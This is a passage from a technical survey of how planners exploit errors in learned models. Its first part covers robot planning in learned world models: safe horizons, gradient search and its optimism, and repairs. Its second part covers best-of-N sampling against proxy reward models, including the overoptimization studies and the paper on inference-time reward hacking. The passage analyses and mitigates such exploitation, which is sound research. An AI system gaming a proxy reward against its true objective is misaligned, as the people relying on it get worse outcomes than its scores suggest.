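δ is the error at the worst state and action, so a model that is excellent almost everywhere but very wrong in one small region has a δ near 1, for which the safe horizon is barely more than 1 + ε. Many robot world models predict a single vector instead of a probability distribution. If the true next state is also a single vector, total variation is 1 whenever the two differ, even slightly. The paper's results cover only finite sets of states and actions, and extending them usefully to robots would probably require an error measure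 that accounts for distance.

But the theorem that reversals exist doesn't show that they are large or that a planner will find them. If a planner considers only policies whose true value is within 0.01 of the best, a reversal among them can lower the value of the chosen policy by at most 0.01. Reversals are common even in planners that work reasonably well. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a world model for simulated control tasks on 600 starting situations, with 64 candidate plans in each. The model's top-ranked plan was actually the best of the 64 only 33% of the time, and the rank correlation between predicted and true order was 0.42. It still did better than the established world model TD-MPC2, which found the best plan 15% of the time and earned less reward from the plans it chose.

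### When looking further ahead helps

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs to estimate what happens afterwards. It usually does this with a *value function*, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state, which it adds to the end of each predicted plan. The value function has errors too. Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues (2022) explain in *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* that, with an exact dynamics model, looking k steps ahead shrinks the effect of these errors by a factor of γ^k, so the only drawback of a longer horizon is the extra computation. The benefit varies by situation. In chess, they note, looking ahead helps little in choosing an opening move but a great deal in a complicated middle game.

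Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, analyze the case in which both the dynamics model and the value function are wrong. Let ε_v be the largest error of the value function and δ the model's total variation error as before. A policy that looks one step ahead with the true dynamics and then relies on the value function falls short of the best policy by at most 2γε_v/(1−γ). For a planner that looks k steps ahead in the learned model, the limit is

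2/(1−γ^k) × (C + ε_p/2 + γ^k·ε_v)

Here ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best plan under the learned models. C is the contribution of model error, which is the sum of a discounted error of up to tδ times the maximum reward for each step t and an error of up to kδ times the maximum value at the end of the plan. Raising k therefore reduces the weight on errors in the value function and increases the weight on errors in the dynamics model.

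For example, if γ = 0.9, rewards are between 0 and 1, the value function is off by at most 0.2, and the search is perfect, the one-step limit is 3.6 out of a possible 10. The five-step limit is 0.58 + 180δ, which is lower if δ is below about 0.017. Lookahead has the better guarantee when the value function is poor compared with the dynamics model. Sikchi and colleagues expect this to be common when data are scarce, and they report that lookahead greatly improved sample efficiency in their experiments.

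The guarantee holds however hard the planner searches, because δ bounds the model's error everywhere. But engineers can measure that error only on data they have collected, so the true δ may be much larger than any error they have measured.

*HaM-World* also tests the horizon directly. Its planner normally looks six steps ahead using the cross-entropy method. The experiment kept the trained models fixed and changed only the horizon, on four simulated tasks. The last column gives the model's squared prediction error after 20 steps, measured in its learned representation:

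| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | 7.3 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | 9.5 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | 14.1 |

Looking further ahead helped on the two tasks with the lowest 20-step error, but only up to a point. Three of the four tasks had a lower return at 20 steps than at six steps, and each decision took three to five times as long. This fits the trade-off in the bound, but prediction error alone doesn't explain how much performance fell, since Reacher had the largest error and lost 16% of its return, while Finger lost 86%.

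The planner also drew the same number of candidate plans at every horizon. A 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a six-step plan, so the search probably got worse as the horizon grew. Some of the loss may come from failing to find plans that the model would score highly, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of model error.

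## Robot planning in learned world models: when more search stops helping

The safe horizon limits how far ahead a planner can trust its model. Designers must also decide how long the planner should search before it acts. In recent experiments, robots plan from camera images in a learned world model, and researchers then execute the plans to see how much of the predicted improvement is real. In the best-studied case, a short search helped, but further search improved only the predicted results. There is less evidence from other tasks, and some of it suggests the opposite.

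### Planning toward a picture

Most of these robots get their goal as an image, and the planner scores a plan by the squared distance between the predicted final vector and the goal vector. A small distance can mislead because the predictor is wrong about where the actions lead, or, even when the prediction is right, because the distance is a poor measure of progress. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* gives an example of the second problem from Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In its plot of a successful run, the distance to the goal rises before it falls.

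The best evidence on longer search comes from AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. The robot senses its own body, sees the maze from above in 64-by-64-pixel images, and has 350 time steps to reach the goal. *CriticJEPA* studies a planner for this task built on H-JEPA, a world model with three levels. The top level plans in large steps toward the goal image. The first state in its chosen plan becomes the target for the level below, and the bottom level chooses the motor commands. Each level starts from at least 100 random plans and improves them with up to 90 gradient steps.

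### Ninety gradient steps in a maze

To find out what the gradient steps achieve, *CriticJEPA* saved the full simulator state at 720 moments when the robot had to plan. From each saved state, it executed the plans the search had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. It then compared the predicted distance to the current target with the robot's actual distance after execution, usually 10 time steps later. Both distances are measured in the model's own representation, so the gap between them comes from wrong predictions, not from a poor measure of progress.

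The executed error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose slightly to 23.4 after 90. Optimism, the executed error minus the predicted error, rose from 8.6 to 16.7, so the predicted error fell from 16.7 to 6.7. The search therefore improved its own score by 10 points but the robot's result by only 1.9. This plateau is much milder than the collapse that heavy-tailed errors can cause, but the planner's score doesn't show it, because the predicted error keeps falling throughout.

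Searching more widely didn't help either. Three runs on the same 50 tasks, differing only in their random starting plans, solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them. Between them, the runs solved 46 of the 50 tasks, so the model could support a good plan for nearly every task. But when the experimenters gave the bottom level five times as many starting plans, the average success rate was 70%, compared with 72% before.

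Some of the failures start at the top level. For tasks that some runs solved and others didn't, *CriticJEPA* decoded the planned subgoals into positions in the maze. In failed runs, 14.3% of the subgoals were within 0.8 metres of a wall and 2.3% were inside one, compared with 7.1% and 0.9% in successful runs. The robot can never reach a subgoal inside a wall, however much the lower levels search.

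### Why the model could rank plans but not improve them

Since the predicted cost of a plan *a* is its true cost minus its optimism ε, the direction in which a gradient planner moves has two parts:

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

The first part lowers the true cost and the second raises optimism. A simple example shows that the second can outweigh the first even when the error is small.

A learned model can rank distant plans correctly even when a gradient search using it ends at a worse plan, because small errors can reverse the slope of the predicted cost. In a simple example, a plan is a single number *a* with a true cost of (a−1)², and the model's optimism, the true cost minus the predicted cost, is 0.1·sin(20a). The prediction is never off by more than 0.1, so the model correctly ranks a = 0.8, with a true cost of 0.04, above a = 0.2, with a true cost of 0.64. At a = 0.5, the true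 cost falls toward a = 1, but the predicted cost falls in the other direction, so a gradient search that starts there and takes small steps settles near a = 0.42. The predicted cost drops from 0.30 to 0.25, while the true cost rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

*CriticJEPA* tested this difference on the robot. At each of 300 saved states, it executed eight plans from each of three sources. The first source was gradient search, run eight times. The second was recorded behavior, taken from moments in the training data when the robot was in a similar state. The third was a proposal network that had learned from the same recordings to suggest plans for a given goal. The frozen world model ranked each set of eight, and the experimenters compared its ranking with the executed results:

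| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best plan | Executed error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded behavior | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of the search results was no better than chance. Its ranking of recorded plans was informative, though far from perfect.

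The likely reason is that each search had already pushed its plan to a very low predicted cost. The remaining differences in predicted cost among eight such plans mostly reflect how far the model underestimates each plan's true cost. Recorded plans differ in real quality, and the model's errors on them are small because it learned from similar data. In the shrinkage formula for the optimizer's curse, the share of a score difference that reflects real quality is therefore large for recorded plans and close to zero for the search results.

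Accurate rankings aren't enough to produce good plans. The model ranked recorded plans most accurately, but the plans chosen from them had the worst executed error because the recorded robot was usually heading somewhere other than the goal. A planner needs candidates that lead toward the goal and stay where the model is accurate. On the 720 states of the first experiment, choosing among 100 network proposals without gradient steps gave an executed error of 20.2, lower than gradient search reached at any length.

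### A weaker case from block pushing

*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) reports two comparisons on Push-T, only one of which isolates the effect of extra search on a single decision. Both use a planner that is a small neural network, which turns gradient information into changes to a plan. The planner returns the plan with the lowest predicted cost among those it has scored, so more updates should normally lower that cost.

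For the controlled comparison, Chen combined eight starting scenes with two related world models, for a total of 16 cases. In each case, the robot first carried out the same ten commands. The next planning call then used 4, 8 or 12 updates, and every later call used 8. The robot succeeded in 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates and 7 cases with 12 updates, and no case that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more.

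All the changes happened in one scene, where the robot failed when the predicted cost was lower with both world models. With the first model, 4 updates produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the robot finished the task at command 25. With 8 or 12 updates, the predicted cost fell to 10.3, and the robot hadn't finished by command 50, when time ran out. With the second model, the robot succeeded after 4 or 8 updates at a predicted cost of 21.7 and failed after 12 updates at a predicted cost of 7.5.

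This is consistent with the AntMaze result but adds little evidence for it. A different set of eight scenes might have shown no change, or a change in the other direction. The cause is also unknown. Chen lists inaccurate predictions, the distance measure, contact between the pusher and the block, and later decisions in the same episode as possible explanations, but says that one example can't establish a mechanism.

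The other comparison tested complete planners on 16 scenes. A version of the cross-entropy method scored 73,177 plans in total and solved 2 scenes. LePlanner, a larger learned planner, scored 216 and solved all 16. The result shows that the number of plans a planner scores is a poor predictor of how well it performs. It doesn't show that scoring more plans does harm, because the planners also differ in their training, size and objectives.

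### Gradient planners that were no more optimistic

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested whether gradient planners are more optimistic than planners that only sample, as they should be if gradients were the main problem, and mostly found no difference. In both test tasks, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals and fails if it touches a hazard. Younger's planner replaces the world model with a linear approximation around the current plan and solves the simpler problem exactly. It accepts the new plan if the full model confirms enough of the improvement, and repeats this process up to 40 times. The approximation comes from the model's gradients, so errors in the gradients could mislead the planner.

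Every planner in the study predicted a higher return than it received. This gap, called optimism here, ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 points when the planners planned 10 steps ahead, from 2.20 to 2.44 at 20 steps, and from 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. When the gradient planner started from a plan found by sampling, it was about as optimistic as the pure sampling planners. When it started from its own previous plan, it was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps. Younger expected some optimism from every planner because the value function learned to estimate better-than-average outcomes in the data.

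Equal optimism could mean that neither kind of planner exploits the model much, or that both do. The sampling planners in the main test drew 65,536 plans in each of six rounds, and each action was only two numbers, so they could search thoroughly. Gradient search in AntMaze also had more freedom. Younger's planner penalizes each step for straying from the current plan, and its networks use unusually smooth activation functions, which make steep errors less likely.

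In the same study, using 128 times as many samples on the easier task raised one sampling planner's return from 0.87 to 1.15. The other planner's return fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its share of failed episodes rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both planners' returns rose, with little change in failures. More search helped in three of these four comparisons, so the AntMaze plateau does not hold in general.

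*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) made gradient planning work with very little optimization. Its planner takes five plans from a learned policy, looks three steps ahead, and improves each plan with a single gradient step. It also penalizes plans with uncertain predictions. The planner evaluates the world model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for the sampling planner it replaced. On 24 simulated control tasks, its average score was 20.5% higher than the sampling planner's when both used the same well-trained policy.

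The results depend heavily on the quality of the starting plans. With a weaker policy, sampling stayed well ahead, scoring 657 against 433 on one group of tasks. When Spieler and Behnke replaced the policy's plans with 512 random ones and allowed five gradient steps, the score on a humanoid running task fell from 531 to 7. Starting from the policy's plans, the single gradient step raised the running score from 496 to 531 and nearly doubled the score on a reaching task. On a button-pressing task, however, success was 67% with the step and 97% without it, though results varied widely between runs. More steps or a longer horizon improved some tasks and harmed others, which Spieler and Behnke think may be due to an inaccurate model.

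Together, these studies suggest that planning failures depend more on how far the search moves a plan from the behavior that the model learned than on the use of gradients. Most of the proposed fixes either extend the region where the model is accurate or keep the search inside it.

### Training the model where the planner goes

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* observes that a world model learns from expert behavior, but a planner uses it to predict the results of actions that no expert would take. On Push-T, the original model made larger errors on the planner's trajectories than on the experts'. The paper tries two fixes, both of which continue training an existing model.

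The first method trains the model on states that the planner visits. It takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory, lets the gradient planner find its own route between them, runs the planned actions in a simulator, and trains the model on the resulting states. The second method needs no simulator. It makes small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to still predict the original next state. This smooths out the steep errors that mislead a gradient planner.

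The table gives success rates for a gradient planner that uses Adam, a standard method for choosing step sizes. The first number is for executing one plan from start to finish, and the second is for replanning along the way.

| Task | Original model | Trained on planner's states | Trained on adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 54%, 76% | 52%, 76% | 82%, 92% |
| PointMaze | 24%, 68% | 14%, 88% | 70%, 94% |
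| Wall | 10%, 80% | 18%, 80% | 34%, 94% |

With replanning, training on the planner's own states helped only in PointMaze, and without replanning it made PointMaze worse. Retraining may move some errors as well as removing others, so that the planner's next search reaches states the new data don't cover. Adversarial training helped in all six comparisons. With adversarial training and replanning, the gradient planner matched the cross-entropy method on Push-T and beat it on the other two tasks. The cross-entropy method, using the original model, scored 92%, 90% and 82%, and gradient planning took about a tenth of its time.

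Adversarial training may have a drawback that doesn't show up in these tasks. The model learns to predict the same outcome for slightly different actions, but near a contact or an edge, such actions can have very different outcomes. A model trained this way could miss a difference that matters for planning.

### Blocking gradients through predicted states

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* changes which gradients the planner may use, without changing the model. Its planner, GRASP, starts with a rough guess at every intermediate state and adjusts the states and actions together until each state matches what the model predicts from the previous state and action. Because GRASP doesn't have to predict the steps one after another, it can check them all at once, which saves time on long plans.

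This freedom gives the search a new way to exploit the model's errors. The paper found that a tiny change to a state, in the direction of the gradient, could make the model predict that the robot would reach the goal in one step, even from far away. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since a change too small to notice can make them mislabel a picture.

GRASP therefore treats the state that enters the model as fixed when it computes gradients. The planner can still change the action and the state that follows. Fixing the input state also removes most of the pull toward the goal, so GRASP adds a penalty for the distance between each one-step prediction and the goal. It also adds random noise to the states to help the search escape dead ends.

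Blocking gradients can't fully solve the problem. The paper proves that any differentiable objective whose best plans always obey the model's dynamics must depend on the gradients that GRASP blocks. So at regular intervals, GRASP takes ordinary gradient steps through the whole predicted sequence. Without these steps, its success rate on 40-step Push-T plans was 1.6%.

With them, blocking the state gradients raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. The cross-entropy method did slightly better at this length, with 61.4%, but GRASP's success rate fell less as plans grew longer. At 60 steps, GRASP succeeded 26.2% of the time, ordinary gradient search 16.4%, and the cross-entropy method 7.2%. But the paper measures success "under the learned world model", so these figures are weak evidence about exploitation. They show that GRASP is better at finding plans that succeed in the model, and the AntMaze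 experiment shows that such success can mean little when a robot carries out the plan.

### Starting near the data and stopping early

*CriticJEPA* uses its findings to build a planner that relies on the world model mainly to choose among proposed plans. The proposal network is trained on recorded stretches of behavior, with the state the robot ended up in treated as the goal. It learns which actions lead from a given state to a given goal, and can then suggest many plans for a new goal. The world model scores these plans and picks one at each level of the hierarchy.

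Before choosing a proposal, the planner can slightly improve each one by taking a few gradient steps on the predicted cost plus an anchor, a penalty proportional to the average squared change from the original proposal. The penalty is negligible for small corrections but grows quickly for larger ones. The planner then makes its choice using the predicted cost without the penalty.

*CriticJEPA* tested the planner on AntMaze with three separately trained world models. Gradient search with H-JEPA solved 67.6% of the tasks, while executing a single unchecked proposal solved 44.7%. Using the world model to choose among proposals raised this to 78.7%, and adding five anchored gradient steps raised it to 89.1%, even with fewer proposals. This last version used about 1/26 as much computation as gradient search.

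A separate test on one world model varied the number of anchored steps. Success was 84.0% with none, 94.7% with two, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. Each figure comes from 150 runs, so the gain from the first two steps is probably real. Using ten or twenty steps did not improve on two, and the small decline could be chance.

The benefit also depends on the task. When a robot arm had to move a cube, a single proposal succeeded every time, while gradient search succeeded about half the time. The proposal network had already learned the task, so the world model could not improve the result. With one version of the model, using five anchored steps and a smaller set of proposals lowered success from 100% to 92%.

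*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search near the data in a different way. Its system monitors a robot arm following an existing policy and plans only when the robot seems to have stopped making progress. The planner starts from the action sequence the policy would have chosen and varies it only along the main patterns of variation in recorded actions, which in one setup reduces the search from 60 numbers to 13. As a result, the search rarely includes jerky or oddly coordinated movements, which are absent from the world model's training data.

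Across 3,000 trials on ten simulated kitchen tasks, the system raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. Crosby and colleagues ran each trial with and without the planner from the same starting point, and found that the planner rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and spoiled 102 that would have succeeded. On four of the tasks, proposals based on recorded actions reached 80.9%, compared with 76.2% for proposals that were smooth but otherwise generic. This 4.7-point difference is the best measure of how much staying close to the data helps, since the rest of the system was the same.

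They say that their proposals reduce model exploitation but don't eliminate it. In one task, the robot had to put a thin wine bottle on a cabinet. The world model sometimes predicted a successful grasp that didn't happen, and the robot knocked the bottle over. Limiting the search to ordinary actions couldn't prevent this, because the imagined grasp started from ordinary actions. Success on that task fell by one percentage point.

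### Replanning

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, replanning with the original model raised success from 54% to 76% on Push-T, from 24% to 68% in PointMaze and from 10% to 80% in Wall. These gains are as large as those from any other repair. They come partly from giving the robot several attempts. After a plan fails, the planner starts again from wherever the robot has ended up, which may be closer to the goal.

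Most planners replan on a fixed schedule. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, replan only when the robot has drifted too far from the state that the model predicted. The amount of drift they tolerate is

ε₀ × exp(−α·d) × exp(−β·L)

where d is the recent gap between prediction and observation, L estimates how strongly the robot's state responds to its actions, and ε₀, α and β are settings that the designer tunes. When a robot arm opens a door, for example, a small movement near the hinge turns the door through a large angle. L is high there, so the planner replans sooner.

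In 50 trials on a real robot arm, Cheng and colleagues' method succeeded 36 times, and replanning at every step succeeded 34 times. That difference is too small to mean anything, but their method made over 80% fewer calls to the world model. Across 30 simulated control tasks, it made 54.5% fewer calls and scored about the same. These results suggest that most of the replanning in a fixed schedule is unnecessary.

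More replanning also may not help a planner that keeps making the same mistake. *CriticJEPA* extended its Push-T runs from 90 to 150 time steps, with replanning throughout, and the success rate of gradient search changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

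## Best-of-N sampling against a learned reward model

A robot can replan after a bad plan, but a language model usually returns a single answer, with no later chance to correct a poor choice. Best-of-N is convenient for studying the effect of a larger search because only the reward model can be wrong and N is the only setting.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Collecting human ratings for thousands of answers to each question would cost too much, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label which answer in each pair was better, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then used best-of-N to select answers by proxy score and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

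They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chosen answers and the base distribution. This is the average, over chosen answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection made each one. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

This follows from assigning each answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 by proxy score. A random answer's percentile is uniformly distributed, while the winner's has density N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of the ratio of the winner's density to the random answer's is log N + (N−1)·log u. Since log u averages −1/N for the winner, the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which is 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

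If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward, measured from that of a random answer, closely followed

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/2b, so the reward peaks there at a²/4b. It returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak comes at 4 nats, for example, best-of-N reaches it with about 150 answers, but needs about 24 million before it does no better than a random answer. Going somewhat past the peak therefore wastes part of the gain without losing all of it.

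Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and reached higher peaks. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, though, because reinforcement learning against the same proxies reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain.

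The smooth curve averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

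The experiment also does not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want, so it would count an answer as a success if both models wrongly scored it highly.

### How much selection the training data can support

More training data gave better results, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, K the largest KL divergence allowed, and σ the standard deviation of true reward among answers. Let p be the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are normally distributed, no selection method can gain more over the base distribution than

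σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The divergence K limits the gain even for a planner that knows every true reward. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing over t gives a limit of σ√(2K). Best-of-N with perfect scores comes close to this limit. With 1,000 answers, it gains 3.24σ, while the limit at the same divergence is 3.44σ.

M limits the planner's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, from which the planner can expect only average reward. The most it can gain is the expected value of the best among roughly 2pM relevant responses, which grows like the square root of the logarithm of that number. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a reward model that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when K and the amount of data are large.

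They conclude that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one adds optimization pressure after that information is used up. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3 nats. Since K is about log N − 1 for best-of-N, N can grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The gains are slow, however. Even if every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

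To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any N. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a line in log M 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M 57.1%. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M. The returns therefore clearly diminish, but the exact form is less certain.

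This experiment doesn't test the rule for choosing K, because the experimenters picked the best N for each proxy after seeing the gold scores. The formula also doesn't explain why true reward falls, because the reward model in their construction is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimizing harder against such an estimate never lowers expected true reward. Trained reward models are worse estimates, mostly on answers unlike their training data.

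### What a small average error guarantees

Engineers usually know how accurate a reward model is on typical answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) works out what this accuracy guarantees about the answer that best-of-N selects. It defines ε² as the average squared difference between learned and true reward over answers drawn from the base distribution.

Rare answers hardly affect this average. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score, while the reward model scores every other answer exactly. Then ε is at most 0.01, but best-of-N returns a worthless answer 0.1% of the time with N = 10 and 63% of the time with N = 10,000.

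The analysis compares the planner with a target policy that gives good answers. An answer's *coverage ratio* is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the base model. If the target policy always gives the same answer, and the base model gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. C is the average ratio over the target policy's answers. When C is high, the good answers are rare under the base model, so the reward model can be very wrong about them without raising ε much.

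No selection method can avoid this problem entirely. For any method and any attainable limit on C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the method falls short of the target's expected reward by at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

with C set to that limit, however many answers it draws. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.025. Only a more accurate reward model or a better base model can lower this bound.

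For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove an upper limit on the shortfall. Once N is large enough compared with C, and leaving out constant factors, it is

C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The term divided by N falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The √N term rises because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as probable as under the base distribution (a bound that also links best-of-N to quantilizers). A rare error can therefore count up to N times as much, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error on the returned answer is at most √N·ε.

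The best N balances the two parts and gives a bound on the shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Making ε ten times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of 4.6, but it reduces the lower bound for all methods by a factor of ten. A tighter analysis of best-of-N can't close this gap, because for every N there is a problem on which the shortfall is this large.

Best-of-N does much better if no single answer has a very high coverage ratio. When N is slightly above the largest ratio, the shortfall is proportional to ε, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This applies to questions whose answers are either right or wrong. If the target picks among the correct answers in proportion to their base probability, every correct answer has the same ratio, which is one divided by the base model's accuracy, or 5 for a model that is right 20% of the time.

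### Chi-squared pessimism

Increasing N in best-of-N sampling makes it more likely both that a better answer is sampled and that the reward model overrates one of the samples. Huang and colleagues separate these effects with a form of *pessimism*, scoring a plan by a low estimate of its value where the model is uncertain. Their method maximizes expected learned reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. This divergence equals (C−1)/2, where C is here the average coverage ratio of the planner's own policy, so the penalty grows as the planner relies more on answers that the base model rarely gives.

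The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by (score − λ)/β if its score is above a cutoff λ, and by zero otherwise. The planner samples from it approximately by rejection sampling:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which these multipliers average 1 over the N answers.
3. Draw another N answers and consider them one at a time. Reject any answer that scores below λ, and accept any other with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible reward.
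4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more random answer.

For example, suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with R = 1 and β = 0.15. The cutoff is 0.5 because that makes the multipliers 0, 0, 1.33 and 2.67, which average 1. The planner accepts an answer that scores 0.7 with probability 0.4 and one that scores 0.9 with probability 0.8. If it keeps drawing from these four answers until it accepts one, it returns the top answer two thirds of the time. With β at 0.05 or less, it always returns the top answer, as best-of-N would.

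A larger N makes the cutoff more accurate and acceptance more likely, but it doesn't change the policy that the planner is trying to sample from. Once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

where C again refers to the target. With β = ε/√C, all three parts equal √C·ε, which matches the lower bound for any method up to a constant. Setting β this way requires knowing C and ε, which engineers can only estimate. True reward can also still decline as N grows if it starts out above the guarantee, but it can't fall below it.

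Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the base model's own accuracy, using the smallest and largest of their four reward models:

| Base model | Smallest: best-of-N | Smallest: chi-squared | Largest: best-of-N | Largest: chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
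| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the poor reward model, best-of-N made every base model worse and chi-squared pessimism prevented the damage. With the good reward model, best-of-N did slightly better on three base models and clearly better on Mistral-7B. The comparison favors pessimism because the experimenters tuned β but kept N at 8,192. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. They think this is because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does well in that case.

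### Win rate instead of expected reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. They argue that outside mathematics and coding, people say which of two answers is better and rarely observe a numerical reward. Developers also train and evaluate reward models on such comparisons. They therefore measure a planner by its *win rate*, the probability that its answer beats a random answer from the base model, with ties counting half.

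They also replace the squared error with e, the probability that the reward model picks the wrong winner between two random answers (disagreements about ties count half). Doubling every score changes the squared error but has no effect on e or on which answer best-of-N returns. Apart from constants, they prove that best-of-N's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

N·e·log(1/e) + E(N/log(1/e))

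Here E(M) is the amount of the target's probability that lies above M times the base probability. It shrinks as M grows, so there is again a falling term and a rising term. For any selection method, there is a problem where the shortfall is at least a constant times the minimum of M·e + E(M) over M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so no method can do much better on this measure.

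The two papers are consistent because a policy can have a nearly perfect win rate and a poor expected reward. Suppose 99% of answers are worth 0.10, almost all the rest are worth 0.11, and one in 10,000 is worth 1. A planner that always finds an answer worth 0.11 has a win rate of 99.5%. Always finding the best answer would raise the win rate by only half a percentage point but multiply the reward by nine. In the 2025 analysis, best-of-N fails on problems that rely on rare answers with high true reward, and Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect win rate.

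When every answer is either right or wrong, the measures agree, because the win rate is then one half plus half the difference between the planner's accuracy and the base model's. Both papers find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

The right measure depends on how much the severity of a failure matters. Win rate seems reasonable for comparing chat answers. But a dangerous answer counts as the same loss as a slightly clumsy one, so a high win rate is poor evidence that a system avoids rare disasters.

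Too large an N still causes overoptimization under win rate. Sriraman and Block propose a remedy simpler than rejection sampling, in which the planner draws N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M by score (the top 20 of 1,000 when M is 50, for example). The shortfall is then at most a constant times E(M) + M·e + 1/N, which does not grow with N. They also construct problems on which chi-squared pessimism has a far worse win rate than this rule, whatever the value of β. M still needs tuning, and they expect most people who can tune N to keep using best-of-N.

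### Finding the best N by calibration

All of these guarantees leave the engineer to choose a setting. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose it by measuring true reward on a sample of answers, for example with a larger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts each proxy score to a percentile u and looks for the N at which the average over the sample of

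true reward × (1 + N·log u) × u^(N−1)

is zero. This average is the rate at which expected true reward changes with N, so it is zero at a peak.

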